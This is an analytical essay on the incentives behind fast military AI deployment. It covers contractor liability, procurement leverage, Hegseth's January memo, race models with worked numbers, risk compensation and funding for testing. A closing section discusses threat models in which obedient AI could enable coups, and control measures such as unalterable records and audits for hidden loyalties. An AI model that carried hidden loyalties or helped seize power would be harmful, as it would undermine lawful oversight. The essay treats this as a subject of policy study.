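When AI products fail in military use, some of the harm falls on people other than the companies that made them, which economists call an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for commercial developers, each of which gains from finishing earlier but bears only part of the added danger.

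American law can widen this gap for military suppliers. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash, and his father blamed the design of the escape hatch. In its 1988 ruling on the case, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how far this defence covers a commercial AI model, since the government doesn't specify its design.

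Suppose extra tests cost a supplier $1 million and cut the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. The failure would do $500 million of damage, but the supplier would lose only $20 million in future sales. The tests are worth $5 million overall but only $200,000 to the supplier, so it will skip them.

The Defense Department suffers much of that damage itself, so it could simply require the tests in its contracts. This is a good reply, but it holds only if officials will answer for failures as much as for delays. In a strategy memo issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the chief digital and AI officer to rank AI projects by speed and impact and report progress every month. Foreign civilians, who may suffer the worst failures, are not parties to the contracts.

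Another argument for mandates is that commanders won't use systems they can't trust. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has mapped its weaknesses, and then bypass it in the field. A rushed evaluation would therefore slow adoption.

The evidence for this is mixed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used an AI model to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this year's campaign against Iran. The department's standard framework for assessing such models isn't due until June 2027, so commanders were willing to use the model without one. Too much trust may be the more likely error in wartime, and Kane and Chaudhry also warn that operators tend to defer to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. Good tests would help correct both too much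 trust and too little, if operators see the results.

A large buyer can also raise standards without general regulation by refusing products that fall short. Basumallik and colleagues call the yearly defence policy law a key vehicle for AI governance, and it has affected more than the military before. The version for 2019 effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It also barred agencies from contracting with companies that relied on such equipment, so many suppliers had to check their own networks.

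The buyer can use this power to get whatever it wants most. In the January memo, Hegseth made the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of public release a "primary procurement criterion" and ordered "any lawful use" wording in contracts for AI services. A company that competes for military work on those terms will invest in fast delivery first.

The government's share of the market also affects what it can demand. In 1962 it bought practically all the integrated circuits that American companies sold, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, and could insist on reliability. By 1968 its share had fallen to a little over a third. AI developers have many other customers and can turn down military terms, as Anthropic did. Government buyers could also use their existing power more skilfully. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons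 from their AI purchases, which they would need to do before writing better requirements.

### The argument for speed

Hegseth took the opposing view in the memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means that a model behaves as its developers intend.

The reasoning behind the sentence seems to be that military AI is a long race and that forces learn mainly by using new systems in the field. On this view, each month spent removing a model's faults is a month in which the United States has neither the model's help nor the lessons from using it. Operators can report the remaining faults, and developers can fix them in the next update.

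The memo contains no estimates of either risk. To decide whether a particular set of tests is worth a 90-day delay, an official would need at least the five quantities in this table. The values shown are invented.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a war begins during the delay | 1% |
| Extra losses in that war from using the older model | $5 billion |
| Chance of a serious failure without the tests | 2% |
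| Cost of that failure | $10 billion |
| Share of such failures that the tests would prevent | 50% |

The delay has an expected cost of 1% × $5 billion, or $50 million. The tests have an expected saving of 2% × 50% × $10 billion, or $100 million, so the department should wait. If the older model would add $20 billion to the losses in a war, the delay costs $200 million and the department should field the new model at once. The expected cost and saving are equal when the older model would add $10 billion to the losses.

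The answer therefore depends on what the system is used for. Hegseth is clearly right about a tool that drafts leave requests, because its failures do little harm. A model that ranks targets is a harder case, yet the 30-day goal applies equally to both. Hegseth's sentence also compares the two risks in total, while a mandate changes each only a little. Even if slowness is the greater danger overall, a test that takes a day and catches a serious fault may well be worth having.

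The main drawback of testing is the time it takes, because it requires relatively little money. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by cutting the office for operational testing from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. That projected saving is less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's 2027 request for research, development and testing. The office has since regained some staff.

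Removing barriers doesn't guarantee speed either. Hegseth gave seven priority projects six months to show first results to users. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. They approve of removing old rules, but think adoption now depends more on trained staff and the capacity to evaluate models.

If officials treat coming second as infinitely bad, they cannot avoid Hegseth's conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes this case in the race to artificial general intelligence.

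In a 2025 model, actors who see coming second as an infinite loss give up their safeguards, however large the shared disaster might be. Few military uses of AI carry such high stakes. For example, fielding a better supply planner a month late would be a limited loss.

The speed of rivals isn't fixed, either. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and so isn't in a country's own interest. This paper is also about artificial general intelligence, and its argument is weaker for ordinary military software, which rivals will probably adopt whatever the United States does.

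### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

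A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At enmity 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.8, Team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.9, B can win by choosing just under 0.6. Winning is worth almost 0.6 to B, while A's victory would be worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so B lowers its safety level. A therefore has to lower its own, but only to 0.6. B would then have to go below 0.3 to win, which would be worth less to it than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it gets from A's victory. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

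The winner's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but it is easy to add one to the example with an enmity of 0.5:

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
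| None | A | 0.6 | 40% |
| A alone must reach 0.8 | B | Just under 0.5 | About 50% |
| Both must reach 0.5 | A | Just under 0.8 | About 20% |

A strict safety rule for team A alone lets team B win and makes a disaster more likely. This supports Hegseth's worry, since American mandates do not bind China. A modest rule for both teams halves the risk, even though A was already safer than the rule requires, because B can no longer cut its safety below 0.5 and A no longer has to guard against that.

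Gan reaches a milder conclusion about one-sided restraint. In a model of three commercial labs, one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together. Its rivals also slow down a little, and the resulting reduction in total risk is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. The two models' results differ on whether one-sided restraint helps, but both support common rules.

The 2013 model also bears on the White House's instruction to compare American adoption with that of rivals. If two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

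| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues stress that ignorance is safest. But armed forces already know a good deal about themselves, so the last two rows are more relevant, and in those rows extra knowledge does no harm and sometimes helps. It helps when it reveals a wide gap, because the leader can then be careful without losing its lead. Learning that it is behind, however, may make a competitor less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

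The model describes a single race and a disaster that hurts everyone equally. Military adoption involves many small races, and a failed supply planner mostly hurts the army that uses it. That army has its own interest in being careful, so the percentages probably overstate the pressure to cut corners on ordinary systems.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Research on control and robustness could reduce how much speed a team gives up for safety. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, halving that loss for both teams would double the winner's safety level to 0.6 and cut the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. The teams in this model care only about winning, but real users may respond to safer technology by using it more or for more dangerous tasks, an effect economists call risk compensation.

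*Notes on risk compensation* explains the effect with a single user and no race. Let S be the amount of safety work that others have done and C the amount of capability the user chooses to deploy. The chance of disaster is C/S. If all goes well, the user gets a value of C plus k, where k is what it already has and would lose in a disaster. It chooses C to maximise:

(1 − C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = (S − k)/2. The table uses k = 10, and its last two columns cap C at 15.

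| Safety work S | C without a limit | Chance of disaster | C with a limit of 15 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 5 | 25% |
| 40 | 15 | 37.5% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 15 | 15% |
| 200 | 95 | 47.5% | 15 | 7.5% |

Doubling the safety work from 20 to 40 makes a disaster more likely, because the user deploys three times as much capability. More safety work keeps raising the risk unless there is a limit on capability, in which case the risk falls once the user reaches it.

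Aircraft followed the second pattern. If they still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be few crashes, so early safety improvements increased the number of accidents. But airlines gain little from flying recklessly, and later improvements made each flight much safer.

Competition can strengthen risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses a race between states and finds that competition can weaken or even reverse the benefit of safety improvements when the states aren't already deploying the riskiest technologies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model of AI companies, treats a complete reversal as very unlikely in practice. It finds that safety research lowers total risk when the companies already operate so close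 to the limit of performance that going further would cost too much, or when the safety improvement is large enough to bring them to that point.

Gan estimates the size of the effect in an invented scenario in which three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut this to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Larger improvements lose between a quarter and a third of their benefit in the same way. A common limit on the labs' pace would cut the risk to about 6%, even with the original level of safety research. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it suggests that safety research is worth funding even in a race, and worth much more alongside limits.

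Hegseth's 30-day goal would keep the department close to the newest models available, so it could do little to respond to safety research by choosing a more capable model. This is a point in AI Forge's favour. But the department could easily respond by giving the same model more dangerous work. A unit that trusts a model to summarise reports, for example, may start using it to recommend targets. The research is more likely to lower total risk if a separate rule requires new approval for each more dangerous use.

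The effect of a safety rule also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it. In this setting, a weak standard imposed only on the specialist can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. Military buyers often get a developer's model through a contractor that builds it into a larger product, so a weak mandate that covers only the contractor could have the same effect.

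### Who benefits from the research

Better control could help a government abuse its power, because a perfectly controllable drone would follow unlawful orders as readily as lawful ones. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that obedient AI systems could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse.

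Uncontrollable weapons would be poor protection against this, since they might also ignore a court or a lawful commander. The same research can restrain the people in charge, for example with records that a commander can't alter, or audits that look for hidden loyalties. Developers could also train military models to refuse to help with a coup. This need not conflict with Hegseth's demand for models without restrictions on lawful uses, because a coup is unlawful. But somebody outside the chain of command has to check. Small Wars Journal points out that NSPM-11 bans censorship and unauthorised surveillance but doesn't create a dedicated body to oversee the bans or require reports on them.

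A related concern is that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns. If the best work on control stays classified, hospitals and power companies will have to repeat it or do without. DARPA's preference for open-source releases from AI Forge answers much of this objection. But Armstrong and colleagues find that hiding capabilities can reduce the danger of a race in some conditions, though it can also prevent the trust that rivals need for an agreement. It would make sense to publish methods by default and classify results about particular weapons.

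*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, 2024) objects to military funding of academic AI research more generally. It examines Defense Department calls for proposals from 2007 to 2023 and argues that calls framed as basic research still draw academics into a war-fighting agenda, and that the "basic research" label shields them from moral questions about how the military will use their work.

The complaint about labels applies less to AI Forge, because DARPA describes the military uses openly. The complaint about the agenda is stronger, because companies and agencies agreed on the research problems before universities joined. Civilians share many, but not all, of those problems. Civilian funding for the same field, like Britain's, would let researchers who object to military work stay in the field without doing it.

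AI research can also influence the military. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises loose "AI safety" claims for departing from established military safety standards, and warns that speculation about a model's intentions can help justify fielding risky systems. A mandate should therefore not accept a finding that a model is "aligned" in place of a measured failure rate.

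### Law that ages and duties without money

Basumallik and colleagues accept that standards set by legislation can quickly become outdated and then be hard to change. A 2023 law specifying tests for chatbots would have missed most of the dangers of today's agents.

The defence policy law has an advantage because Congress passes a new one every year and can use it to change earlier mandates. Basumallik and colleagues give the example of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction. It began as a proposed amendment to the defence policy law, and Congress later used the yearly law to expand it. Congress can also set an end date. The team that will assess the department's AI models, for example, is due to close at the end of 2030.

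Rules outside statute are easier to update and easier to remove. In the January memo, Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth included barriers in test and evaluation among the "operational risks" to remove. Anyone who considers a test essential therefore has a strong reason to put the duty to run it into law, even if they leave the method to the department.

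An unfunded mandate can be worse than none if it persuades people that someone is doing the work. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, complains that an $87.6 billion emergency budget request in June included no dedicated money for the AI software that the President's directives require. Lackey's company sells such software and could benefit from the funding. But Kane and Chaudhry make a similar complaint about safety, writing that NSPM-11 did not say which office was responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it. The memorandum did direct named officials to write test methods, but it did not specify who should pay for the testers.

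Reports to Congress can add to the false assurance. The Defense Department had to write 500 in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael said that AI could draft a report in five hours instead of 200. If that were true of every report, it would save 273,000 hours a year. The saving would be welcome if staff spent some of that time on inspections, but a fluent report can look the same whether or not anyone has tested the system it describes.

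Even an unfunded mandate can reveal a lack of money. Auditors could identify seven vacancies in the responsible AI office, as Oliverio reported, because the department had authorised ten posts. Congress could make such gaps easier to find by asking for figures that are hard to obscure with vague wording, such as how many trials the testers ran, how many the system failed, and how many testers the office employed.
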